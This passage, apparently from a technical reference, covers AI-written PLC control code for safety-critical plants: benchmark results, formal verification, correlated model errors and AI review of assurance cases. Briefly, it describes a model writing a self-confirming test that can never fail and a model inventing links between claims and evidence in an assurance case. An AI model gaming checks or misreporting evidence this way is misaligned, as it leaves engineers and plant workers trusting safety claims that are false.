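Suppose a plant allows at most one draft in 10,000 to have a serious flaw that its checks miss. If an experienced engineer's drafts have a serious flaw one time in 100, the checks can miss at most 1% of the flaws. If the plant has no good figures for a new model and cautiously assumes five in 100, the checks can miss at most 0.2%. If careful records later showed that the model's drafts were flawed only one time in 200, the checks could miss up to 2%. In this invented example, the plant needs extra checking because it doesn't know how often the model makes serious mistakes, and better evidence could make that checking unnecessary.

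The calculation also assumes that checks catch a model's mistakes as easily as an engineer's, which may not be true. A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and reviewers can't rely on its explanation of the code. But some of its mistakes are easy to find. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots, all since superseded, for C++ that fully complied with MISRA's rules. A commercial checker found between 13 and 67 violations in each program, which the team could fix before anyone read the code.

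Using the same model to write both the code and the tests calls for particular caution. Seres gives an example in which a model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor signal into a temperature. The test should compare the function's answer with one worked out separately, but it gets the expected answer by calling the same function again, so the test can never fail. People write bad tests too, but IEC 61508 and DO-178C already require independent people to do some checks, and a second request to the same model doesn't provide that independence.

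A rule that AI-written code always needs more evidence would also have drawbacks. Thomas and Wagner warn against unwarranted rejection of AI tools as well as over-reliance on them. Such a rule would keep older, worse interlocks in service for longer. It would also give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI, and reviewers would then not know which code to check more closely.

Asking more of a model than of a person is also inconsistent. Standards set the required checks by integrity level and, beyond general rules on competence, don't require more for an engineer who is tired, new to the job or known for careless work. If a company counted how often its engineers' drafts were flawed, it might find that some engineers did worse than the model, and it would then have as good a reason to check their work more closely as it has to check the model's.

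For the interlock, it makes sense to keep the SIL 3 target and all the usual SIL 3 checks, and to add others because a model drafted the code. An engineer who hasn't seen the draft should decide what the valve must do for each hazard, including a lost signal, and a different person should write the tests from those decisions. The plant should also record which model produced the draft and from what request. If another plant later finds that the model tends to write code that holds the last good reading when a sensor fails, engineers can use that record to decide which valves to check first.

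## How good is AI-written control code now?

AI models write short, self-contained control programs correctly most of the time, but they usually fail when several independent jobs share machinery. Published scores vary widely because researchers measure different things. ABB's researchers compared a model's designs with reference designs and found 98.6% of the main connections correct. When a group in South Korea ran generated programs in simulated plants, the best model's programs finished the hardest jobs about a quarter of the time.

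### From written requirements to a diagram

Spec2Control, the ABB tool from the reactor example, starts with a control narrative, a prose document describing how a plant should run. It produces a function block diagram, in which ready-made blocks for things like sensors and valves are connected by lines. Koziolek and colleagues, who work for ABB, divide the process into seven steps:

1. Decide how to split the narrative, usually by section. In the prototype, the user chooses.
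2. Extract the text of one section.
3. Have a language model pick the blocks and the control strategy the section needs. For the fertiliser reactor it picked ratio control, which keeps two inflows in proportion.
4. Have the model write the logic in a compact notation. It creates the blocks, connects them, sets limits and adds interlocks and alarms, then checks the result for gaps.
5. Turn the notation into a diagram, using an ordinary program with no AI.
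6. Open the diagram in the usual engineering software, where an engineer corrects and tests it.
7. Load the finished logic onto the controller.

Customers' narratives are confidential, so the researchers used a language model to write ten new ones, for plants such as a refinery, a steelworks and a paper mill. ABB's control engineers checked that they were realistic. Each of the narratives' 65 sections became a test case. GPT-5 chose the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the connections that the strategies required, and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. It missed or made up the other five.

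The 98.6% figure leaves out much of what matters for safety. It covers only about two to five connections per section, although a whole diagram could have as many as 68. It also excludes the "glue logic" (the conditions, timers and arithmetic that join the main blocks), because there are many correct ways to write it. Part of the reactor's interlock is glue logic. The researchers also report that their small block library made some safety features awkward to build, including permissive ranges like the reactor's 20% to 90%, and that the model then improvised or left the feature out.

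The researchers also did not run the logic against a real or simulated plant, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They argue that the blocks are well tested, and that plants already simulate new logic and run acceptance tests on it before using it.

The claimed labour saving of 94% to 96% is an estimate, since nobody timed engineers doing the work with and without the tool. The researchers estimated that reviewing a typical section takes 43 minutes, and assumed that drawing it by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. They allowed five minutes for correcting the tool's output. They left out the review time because the review is necessary either way.

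With review included, a section would take 48 minutes with the tool and 128 to 171 minutes without it, a saving of 63% to 72%. If the model's diagram took twice as long to review as a colleague's, the saving would fall to between 29% and 47%. ABB, which is building the tool into its products, has a commercial interest in the higher figure. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a different assistant saved an average of 45% of development time, based on internal projects at the robot maker KUKA, where some of them work.

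### Running the code in a simulated plant

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested what generated programs do to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the machinery according to the program's outputs, then calculates the sensor values that the program will read in the next scan. Half of the 100 tasks involve moving machinery and half involve handling materials. Each program runs under several conditions, such as a faster or slower gripper, for a total of 473 cases.

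The researchers report three measures:

- **Task success** means that the plant reaches the required state in time, with all the required steps in the right order.
- **Safety violation** means that the program breaks a stated safety rule at any point, for example by moving a machine while an interlock forbids it. A program can succeed at its task and still do this.
- **Execution gap** is the share of cases that fail the task, break a safety rule or both, among those whose program passed a preliminary check. That check covers only the program's format and its inputs and outputs, so it is far weaker than an engineer's review.

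GPT-5.5 wrote a program for each task three times. Its results depended heavily on how much coordination the task needed:

| Difficulty | Motion: success | Motion: safety violation | Materials: success | Materials: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one basic function | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium: several functions in one job | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard: separate jobs sharing equipment | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

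Across both kinds of task, it succeeded in 84% of easy cases and 24.5% of hard ones. The violation rates count only cases that ran in the simulator. Of the 1,393 cases that passed the preliminary check, 520 then failed, broke a safety rule or both, an execution gap of 37%.

In one of the hard tasks, the program has to coordinate assembly, inspection, rework and removal of products on a single rotating table, and clear every tool out of the way before the table turns. The number of signals may add to the difficulty of sharing equipment, since the hard motion tasks have an average of 128 input and output signals, compared with nine for the easy ones. Doubling the time limit raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate only from 62.7% to 64.0%, so slow programs explain little of the failure rate.

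Most of GPT-5.5's bad results would be easy to notice. In 504 of the 520 cases the plant did not do its job, so an engineer trying out the program would probably see the problem. In 215 of those 504 the program also broke a safety rule, which could make the trial dangerous if people were near the machine. The other 16 cases are more worrying because the program broke a safety rule but finished the job, so production would have looked normal. They made up about 2% of the cases where GPT-5.5's programs finished the job, compared with about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

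Some violations would not endanger anyone. For example, one task forbids switching on a motor-driven axis before the program has accepted a request, even if the axis would not move.

### The gripper that lifts too early

Kim and colleagues illustrate the execution gap with a gripper that has to take hold of a part before a lift raises it. A simplified version of the faulty program might look like this:

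```
Grip := TRUE;
Delay(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := Delay.Q;
```

The program's first line closes the gripper, the second starts a timer, and the third raises the lift after 150 milliseconds. In one of PLCWorld's gripper tasks, closing takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds. The program works if the gripper closes in 120 milliseconds, but if it takes 180, the lift starts 30 milliseconds too early and leaves the part behind.

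The program gives its commands in the right order, so a test that looked only at the order of its outputs would pass it. So would a trial on one machine with a fast gripper. The fault might appear months later, when the gripper had worn and slowed down. The solution is to wait for a sensor to confirm that the gripper has hold of the part:

```
Lift := Grip AND Holding;
```

The flawed reactor interlock makes a mistake similar to the gripper program's. The interlock assumes that an old reading is still the current level, and the gripper program assumes that the gripper has closed because time has passed. Both programs could have used a sensor signal to check.

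### How far the PLCWorld results apply

The main PLCWorld results come from single attempts. The models had no tools and could not run or correct their code, which is not how a careful engineer would use them. The simulator also leaves out contact forces and bending, and the researchers have not compared it with real equipment.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The success rate across all cases rose from 2% for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 63% for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The 24.5% on hard tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

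### Does it help if the model can test and revise?

Testing and revising helps with some kinds of error, but the gains have been small for the stronger models. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 PLC programming tasks and compared all of each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. On the first attempt, 96.7% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, but only 84.4% behaved correctly.

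One of the errors they found, in a program by GPT-4o, shows why they checked every scan. The program was meant to shift a row of four bits by one place to make room for a new value, but it copied the bits in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote the whole row. When the row was 1111 and the new value was 0, the result should have been 0111 but was 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and the outputs were right again. If the bits had controlled four valves, three would have been in the wrong position for two scans. Five of the models wrote 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, and a test that checked only the final scan would have missed 98 of them.

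Chen and colleagues then built a system that tests its own work. The model first writes tests from the requirements. In a separate conversation, it writes five versions of the program and gets one chance to repair any that do not compile. The system runs the tests on the usable versions and keeps the one that does best. This raised the average success rate of the eight models from 74.6% to 83.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 84.4% to 86.7%.

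The tasks were also small, with a median reference program of 29 lines. The models' first attempts succeeded 87% of the time when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% of the time when it had more than 80.

Tu and colleagues tested a more capable agent, SemaPLC, on 65 tasks adapted from Spec2Control's ten narratives, and this time they ran the code. SemaPLC can load its program into a test controller, set the inputs and read the outputs. With GPT-5.5, all 65 programs compiled, but their outputs scored only 65.4 out of 100 for agreement with those of hidden reference programs.

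That is much lower than Spec2Control's 98.6%, although the tasks came from the same plant descriptions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Tu and colleagues used a different model and asked for text instead of diagrams. They also required each sampled output to match the reference exactly, so a sound design that worked slightly differently could lose points. But running the code exposed errors that comparing connections could not.

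In one refinery task, a controller setting should be 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow sensor fails, with the sensor failure taking priority. A draft from SemaPLC used 2,500 for both. The draft compiled, but the agent saw the wrong value when it simulated a low flow, and corrected the program. An older system wrote code that set the right value for a failed sensor but then overwrote it if the flow was also low. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, letting the agent run its code raised the average score from 43.7 to 54.1.

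SemaPLC did less well in PLCWorld. Kim and colleagues adapted it and three other systems that check and revise their code, all using GPT-5.5. SemaPLC succeeded in 55% of cases and the four systems ranged from 53% to 63%, compared with 61% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5 alone. On a sample of 18 tasks, SemaPLC typically used about 45 times as much text per task as a single attempt.

The most likely reason is that none of the four systems could try its program in the simulated plant before submitting it. They could check whether the code compiled or whether it matched their own interpretation of the requirements, but in at least one case the code and the checks contained the same mistake. Kim and colleagues did not test an agent that could run its program in the simulation, but an agent that could detect the lift leaving the part behind would have a much better chance of fixing the gripper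 program.

Some older scores in this field deserve extra caution because the tests were faulty. PLC engineers who audited, on behalf of Tu and colleagues, a published set of 117 tasks found defects in the checks for 43 of them, including wrong constants and contradictions.

### Coding rules

Umer had five chatbots write checksum programs, which detect corrupted data, and tested the code against MISRA's coding rules. The programs were only 52 to 69 lines long, but together they broke the rules 155 times.

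The number of violations makes the code seem worse than it is. The most common violation, with 44 instances, was an automatic conversion between number types that can be negative and types that cannot. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. Only one was in the checksum code itself, and ChatGPT fixed it when Umer pointed it out. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but was the only one that failed to compile.

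*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison, between two small safety-critical programs written by engineers at the truck maker Scania and versions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The researchers put the human and AI versions through the same four automatic checks: a compiler, a MISRA checker, a tool that looks for forbidden interactions with other software, and a tool that tries to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

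The first program stops an electric truck's gearbox from operating when that could make the motor spin too fast. The engineers' version passed the proof but broke required MISRA rules six times. Both of Claude's versions passed all four checks. GPT-4o's version failed only the MISRA check.

The second program warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. The tool proved that the engineers' version met its specification, but could not prove this for any of the three AI versions within ten minutes. Those versions may still be correct, because some correct code is hard to verify.

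Neither result clearly favors the AI or the engineers. Scania allows some things that MISRA's standard rules forbid, so the engineers' six violations were not necessarily mistakes. The human versions also had an advantage, because the researchers had the engineers' code when they wrote the specifications and used it to settle unclear requirements. The researchers call the AI experiments preliminary and report only six AI-written programs.

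### Security flaws

AI-written code often contains security flaws, but it is less clear that it contains more than human code does. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for routine automation scripts, the kind an office worker might use without asking a programmer. Every script had exploitable flaws. Of the 17 types of flaw, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the chatbots and nine in code from all three, so switching chatbots would not have removed most of them. Claude Code, an AI tool, identified the flaws, so the counts depend on its reliability.

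Other figures are lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, with no improvement in newer and larger models. It also cites a study of 7,703 public files labelled as AI-written. Python had the highest rate of flaws, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. Without the same figures for human programmers, none of these results shows that AI made the code less secure. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) criticises security benchmarks in general because they typically have no matching human code.

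In some of the strongest recent evidence, AI-written code matches human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code in real projects that AI had probably written with similar code by people. The two had a similar structure, and which was more secure depended on the programming language. But people had already chosen to include this AI code in their projects, and they may have rejected or repaired the worst of it. The results are therefore better evidence about AI code that programmers have selected than about what a model first produces.

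Rates measured in office scripts and public projects also don't transfer easily to a PLC. A web program that accepts text from strangers can fail in ways that a 20-line interlock can't, and the interlock's security depends more on who can change its code or send it false readings.

### Do human engineers do any better?

These studies don't show whether AI writes better or worse PLC code than people do, because Kim, Chen, Tu and Koziolek and their colleagues did not give engineers the same tasks under the same conditions. Kim and colleagues' reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule, so the tasks are possible. But the researchers could run and correct their programs, and the models could not. Chen and colleagues' reference programs score 100% automatically because they define the right answer. An engineer who had to write a program with 128 signals in one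 attempt, without running it, would probably make mistakes too.

The Scania experiment and the study of public projects come closer to a fair comparison. Both gave mixed results, as did the AUMOVIO project described earlier.

The earlier calculation of how much checking the fertiliser plant's AI-written interlock needs used invented rates of one flawed draft in 100 for an engineer and five in 100 for a model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, about 12 in 100 of GPT-5.5's first drafts compiled and then failed. If interlocks failed at the same rate, and the plant wanted no more than one in 10,000 to enter service with a serious flaw, its checks could miss only about one flaw in 1,200. That limit is probably too strict, because many of the failures in the tests would do no harm in a plant. The rate of one in 100 for engineers is still a guess.

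A company could measure both rates itself by giving several engineers and a current model the same requirements, simulator and time, then having testers look for faults without knowing who wrote which program. The test should also include engineers who use the model as an assistant, since most plants are likely to work that way.

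## Can proof, review or a second AI make up for an untrusted author?

A mathematical proof can make up for an untrusted author completely, but only for properties somebody has written down. Human reviewers and other AI models can look for problems outside the written specification, but they often overlook the same things as the author and each other.

### How a proof replaces trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do. A separate program, the checker, tests whether each logical step in the proof follows a fixed set of rules.

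With this arrangement, the author of the program and the proof doesn't have to be reliable. If a model writes a program that breaks the specification, no valid proof that the program meets it exists. If the model writes a faulty proof of a correct program, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because a hallucinated proof only means another attempt. He would rather have a proof of AI-written code than a human review of it. The checker also protects against a saboteur, whose proofs have to pass it too.

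The specification of the reactor interlock could be a single line of logic:

AcidPermit ⇒ (20 < Level < 90)

This means that whenever the program permits acid, `Level` is between 20% and 90%. The flawed interlock from the start of this reference satisfies this property because its last line permits acid only when `Level` is in that range. The proof takes one step and covers every possible value of `Level`. The property still holds after the cable breaks, when the stored value stays at 60 and the tank overflows.

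The specification is inadequate because `Level` is a number in the program's memory, not the amount of liquid in the tank. A better version also requires a sound signal (∧ means "and"):

AcidPermit ⇒ LT104_OK ∧ (20 < Level < 90)

The flawed program does not satisfy this line. A verification tool would find a counterexample two scans long, in which the sensor reports 60% in the first scan and the signal fails in the second, but the program still permits acid. Adding `LT104_OK AND` to the program's last line fixes the fault and makes the proof possible. But whoever improved the specification must already have thought of the broken cable, just as a tester would have had to.

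The improved line still has gaps. A program that never permits acid satisfies it, so the plant also needs a line specifying when acid must flow. If crystals on the transmitter made it send a valid signal with the wrong level, the proof would still hold while the tank overflowed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that easier proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification and modelling. They have a commercial interest in this claim, since their employer sells formal verification, but the interlock supports it because the proof takes one step and all the difficulty is in deciding what to prove.

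### FORGE and three robot controllers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that uses failed proofs to tell a model what to fix. A model, Claude Opus 4.8 in their experiments, writes a robot controller in the programming language Java, using only a restricted set of constructions. Ordinary programs with no AI then extract the controller's states and the transitions between them, and turn these into input for three verification tools:

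- Dafny checks that each transition does what its specification requires.
- FDR4 looks for states where the controller would stop responding or loop forever.
- Isabelle proves that every state has a way forward and that certain conditions always hold.

If a tool reports a failure, FORGE traces it to particular lines of Java and gives the model an instruction for correcting them. The cycle repeats until the code passes all three tools.

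| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Single attempts that passed | Runs that passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical-detecting robot | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

Each of the 15 runs with feedback needed two or three rounds. To test whether the proofs were responsible, the researchers did another 15 runs in which the model saw only compiler errors and similar basic checks. All 15 ended with code that failed at least one verification tool. In six of them the code failed only Dafny, and in two it failed only Isabelle, so dropping either tool would have missed some bad results.

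The score of 0 out of 30 makes the single attempts look more dangerous than they were. Eleven of them didn't compile, which any programmer would notice. All ten for the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle flagged an empty final state that the researchers describe as harmless in the Java program. The experiment shows that feedback from proofs gets code through the verification tools. It doesn't show how many of the corrected faults could have hurt anyone.

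FORGE's early templates sometimes produced a specification that was simply "true". Every program satisfies that specification, so proving it shows nothing about the code. The researchers strengthened the templates and added an automatic check for empty specifications.

They also wrote the structured requirements themselves, because the published descriptions of the robots were too loose or in the wrong form. FORGE checks that every requirement has some code, but it cannot detect a missing requirement. Given the reactor's original text, it could have verified an interlock that did not handle the broken cable. No one has proved that FORGE's translation from Java preserves the program's meaning, either. Wei and colleagues therefore offer its output as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

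### Proof tools for PLC programs

Engineers can also prove properties of PLC programs directly. The physics laboratory CERN has used its own tool, PLCverif, since 2019. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, report that PLCverif found safety faults in an accelerator's beam interlock program that human reviewers had missed.

PLCverif's default method examines a limited number of scans, so it would miss a fault that appears only after a counter has run for longer. It can also use a method that covers all future scans, but this is slow for programs with large timers or counters. ESBMC-PLC+ uses a technique called *k*-induction, which has two steps:

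1. Check that the property holds for the first *k* scans.
2. Prove that if the property has held for any *k* scans in a row, it will also hold for the next one.

Together these cover every scan the PLC will ever run. For the corrected interlock, *k* = 1 is enough, because the last line enforces the rule whatever happened earlier. On small test programs that used timers, ESBMC-PLC+ was 400 to 2,000 times faster than PLCverif's method for covering all scans.

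A proof can also fail because the real controller differs from the mathematical model of it. Many proof tools treat whole numbers as unlimited in size, but on some cheap controllers they can't exceed 32,767. Suppose one of these controllers converts a sensor reading between 0 and 1,023 into a percentage by multiplying by 100 and dividing by 1,023. When the tank is 96% full, the reading is 983 and the product should be 98,300, which is too large and wraps round to 32,764. The controller then calculates a level of 32%, and the interlock would permit more acid even though the program had been proved correct for unlimited whole numbers.

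*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), by the same researchers, checked 123 real programs for this kind of fault. When the researchers modelled the small numbers but let the sensors send any value, the tool raised false alarms about 54 programs. All 54 alarms disappeared once they also modelled the range of values the sensors could send. They found real faults only in programs they had written to contain them, so the problem seems rare. False alarms are still a problem, because an engineer who has investigated 54 of them may not look closely at the next.

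### The largest AI-written proofs of 2026

Until recently, proofs about large programs took experts years. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 per line of code. A proof-checking program verified the proof, so the researchers did not have to read it. They also proved their result for the compiled program that the processor runs, so the result does not depend on the compiler being correct.

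The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and one in the standard mathematical description of the RISC-V processor. The AI had help from the two researchers, who designed the method, were closely involved in the specifications, and gave it instructions about three times as long as their paper.

The researchers proved a narrower claim than "xv6 has no bugs". They proved, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. This gap would be serious for an emergency cooling pump, because the plant would need proof that the pump starts in time as well as proof that it never does anything forbidden.

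Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that covered more software but proved less about it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks when a program enters a library at one of 239 specified points. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines.

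Proofs like these rule out the kind of fault behind the CrowdStrike outage, in which a program read past the end of a list. They would not catch the flawed interlock, because it never crashes or accesses the wrong memory.

AI can write the specifications as well. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three existing projects, decided what to prove, and produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems with almost no human work. They also found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems, because a model can prove many theorems about a program without proving the one that matters for safety.

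### Who checks the checker?

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. In August 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, published two reports on soundness bugs, faults that could let a checker accept a proof of something false. Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs.

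Lean now comes with four extra checkers, and a user can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that its method of checking is sound. That checker could still go wrong if the compiler that built it had a bug. So the developers had AI translate it into another programming language, proved that the translation followed the same method, and built it with a different compiler. It's very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

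*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena Project, calls a Lean check an important signal but advises readers to run their own tests first if AI wrote the Lean code. For a control program, the most important extra check is to read the theorem and ask whether it describes a safe plant, because even a perfect checker would have accepted the interlock's first specification.

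### Do separate checks fail separately?

If a specification may be incomplete, a plant's operators could ask somebody else to check it for omissions. The value of a second opinion depends on how often it is wrong in the same places as the first.

The 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson shows how much human programmers' mistakes can overlap. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

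Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models that each picked one of them at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. None of these tests involved control code, but the chatbots in the security study described earlier also shared most of their types of flaw.

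A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers miss the same flaws. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws independently, only 1% will get past both. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from gaps in the requirements they share. Neither reviewer can see those flaws, which are 5% of the total. If their other misses are independent, about 5.3% of flaws will get past both, and ten more reviewers with the same requirements could not bring the figure below 5%.

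The best second check may be one that uses different information, even if its author is no better than the first. Choosing a model from another company helps against mistakes peculiar to one model, but not much when both models read the same incomplete or ambiguous text.

### A sensor that two checks misread

One PLCWorld test shows this in a single program. In this simulated task, a gripper has to release a part onto a receiver. An input called X22 turns on when the receiver has the part. The correct program opens the gripper, waits for X22 to turn on, and then reports that the job is finished.

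Kim and colleagues gave the task to their version of Agents4PLC, a workflow in which a model writes a PLC program and the properties it must satisfy. A verification tool then tries to prove that the program satisfies them. The model, GPT-5.5, misread X22 as meaning that the receiver was *ready* for the part, so its program would not open the gripper until X22 turned on, which could not happen until the gripper opened.

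The generated properties contained the same mistake. One required X22 to be on whenever the program opened the gripper before the job was complete. The program satisfied this property, so the verification tool correctly passed it. But in each of three tests in the simulated plant, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans and the part never moved.

The tool missed the problem because it treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any time. It had no model of the gripper, the part or the receiver, so it could not detect that X22 would stay off forever. The simulator could expose the mistake because its rules for when X22 turns on did not come from GPT-5.5's reading of the task.

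This failure was safe, because a gripper that never opens doesn't drop anything. A similar misreading could be dangerous elsewhere. If a model treated "valve has received the close command" as equivalent to "valve is closed", both the program and the properties it wrote might allow a worker to enter a pipe while acid was still flowing.

Generated properties can still be useful. Agents4PLC verified its properties for 11 of the 100 PLCWorld tasks, and those 11 programs succeeded in 37 of 40 test cases without breaking a safety rule. All three failures came from the gripper program. A pass was therefore good evidence in this small group, although the tasks may have been easier than most. The bigger limitation was that few programs passed, because verification ran out of time on 69 tasks.

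LLM4PLC, another workflow in the same study, had a different weakness because it formally checked a plan that the model had written, not the finished PLC program. If the program doesn't follow the plan, a proof about the plan gives little assurance about the plant.

### A second model as a reviewer

A second AI model is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If the model reports that the acid valve stays open when the cable breaks, an engineer can check this by simulating a broken cable. No single test like this can confirm a report that the program looks fine.

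Models can find faults that ordinary automatic tools miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of having models look for logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. The flawed interlock is an example, because it doesn't crash or do anything else that an automatic tool would flag as an error. The simplest of the four methods worked best, so a plant could try it without building anything elaborate, although it should first test the method on its own kind of code.

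Asking a model to write a formal description of a program can expose faults too, even if nobody finishes the proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet answer the question "is this code correct?"

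The reviewing model should at least start in a new conversation. If it can see the author's explanation that holding the last value prevents flicker, it may accept that explanation without checking further. It would be better still to give the reviewer the list of hazards and a working simulator, and ask it to make the tank overflow.

### What human reviewers can catch

People may know things nobody wrote down, which gives them a large advantage over a second model. An engineer who has worked at the plant may remember that LT-104's cable runs past a hot pipe and has failed twice. A model could not learn this from the documents, however carefully it read them.

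But people review code more slowly than models write it. At ABB's estimate of 43 minutes a section, reviewing the 65 sections in the Spec2Control study would take about 47 hours, more than a working week. If a plant uses AI to produce ten times as much code and employs the same reviewers, each section will get a tenth of the review time or the code will have to wait.

Reviewers can also trust AI-written work too much. In the study described earlier, programmers judged postconditions confidently but badly. Postconditions are part of a specification, so misplaced trust is a problem for formal verification as well as for ordinary review. Many of those programmers might have approved the line in the interlock's first specification that said acid should flow only when the level is between 20 and 90, without noticing that it didn't mention the sensor.

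Some faults are easy for a careful reviewer to find. The limits of 20 and 90 are in both the requirement and the code, so the reviewer can compare them. A missing case is harder to find because there is nothing on the page to compare. Timing faults are even harder. The earlier gripper program with the fixed delay looks correct unless the reviewer knows how long the gripper takes to close.

Counting how many planted faults reviewers find, as suggested earlier, can't prove that they are good enough for the strictest uses. In the earlier example of a new model with an uncertain error rate, the plant's checks had to miss no more than 0.2% of flaws. By the formula for the length of a failure-free test, reviewers would have to find about 1,500 planted faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they meet this limit. Even then, the planted faults might be easier to find than real ones.

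This suggests dividing the work between people and proof tools. A tool can check that thousands of lines of code satisfy a specification, without the lapses that occur when human reviewers get tired or assume a colleague has already looked. People can then spend their time on the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code (one line of logic for the interlock), and on the hazards it should cover.

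This division works less well when the specification is long and complicated. A program with 128 signals may need hundreds of such lines, and reviewers could miss a gap in them just as they could in the code.

### AI that writes or judges assurance cases

The results of all these checks go into the system's assurance case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They add that producing such cases by hand is error-prone and can take months, citing a 2025 NASA report by Graydon and Lehman, among other work.

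People may therefore want a model to write them. A model could help by putting test results into a standard format or noticing that a claim has no evidence attached, but it could also invent the connection between a claim and its evidence. Suppose the case for the interlock includes this sentence: "Test 14 shows that the valve closes when the level is unknown." If Test 14 really used a working sensor that read 95%, the sentence is false, but a reader would have to open the record of Test 14 to find that out.

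Writing the case can also reveal gaps, as writing a detailed design can, and a plant that has a model write it may lose that benefit.

Reviewing the finished case is difficult for people too. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers often know less about the system than its developers do, and may have to find the argument in hundreds of pages. Some check how the case is presented but neglect to check whether the argument works.

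Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and gave four models cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up and sometimes gave advice too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

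Newer models would probably do better, since all four are now well out of date. Scoring the reviews is a more lasting problem. The researchers' numerical measures were coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review could score well on all three and still miss the one flaw that makes the system unsafe. A more direct test would plant known flaws in assurance cases, such as the false claim about Test 14, and count how many the model found.

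Models may be most useful for suggesting reasons to doubt parts of an assurance case. Safety engineers call these reasons "defeaters." A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, such as another test in which the valve stayed open. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that Test 14 never disconnected the sensor. A model can suggest dozens of possible defeaters, and an engineer can look into each one. Bad suggestions waste some time, but they don't add false claims to the case. However, a model's failure to find defeaters doesn't show that the case is sound, so the plant shouldn't count it as evidence.

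## Can a system be built so that faulty generated code does limited harm?

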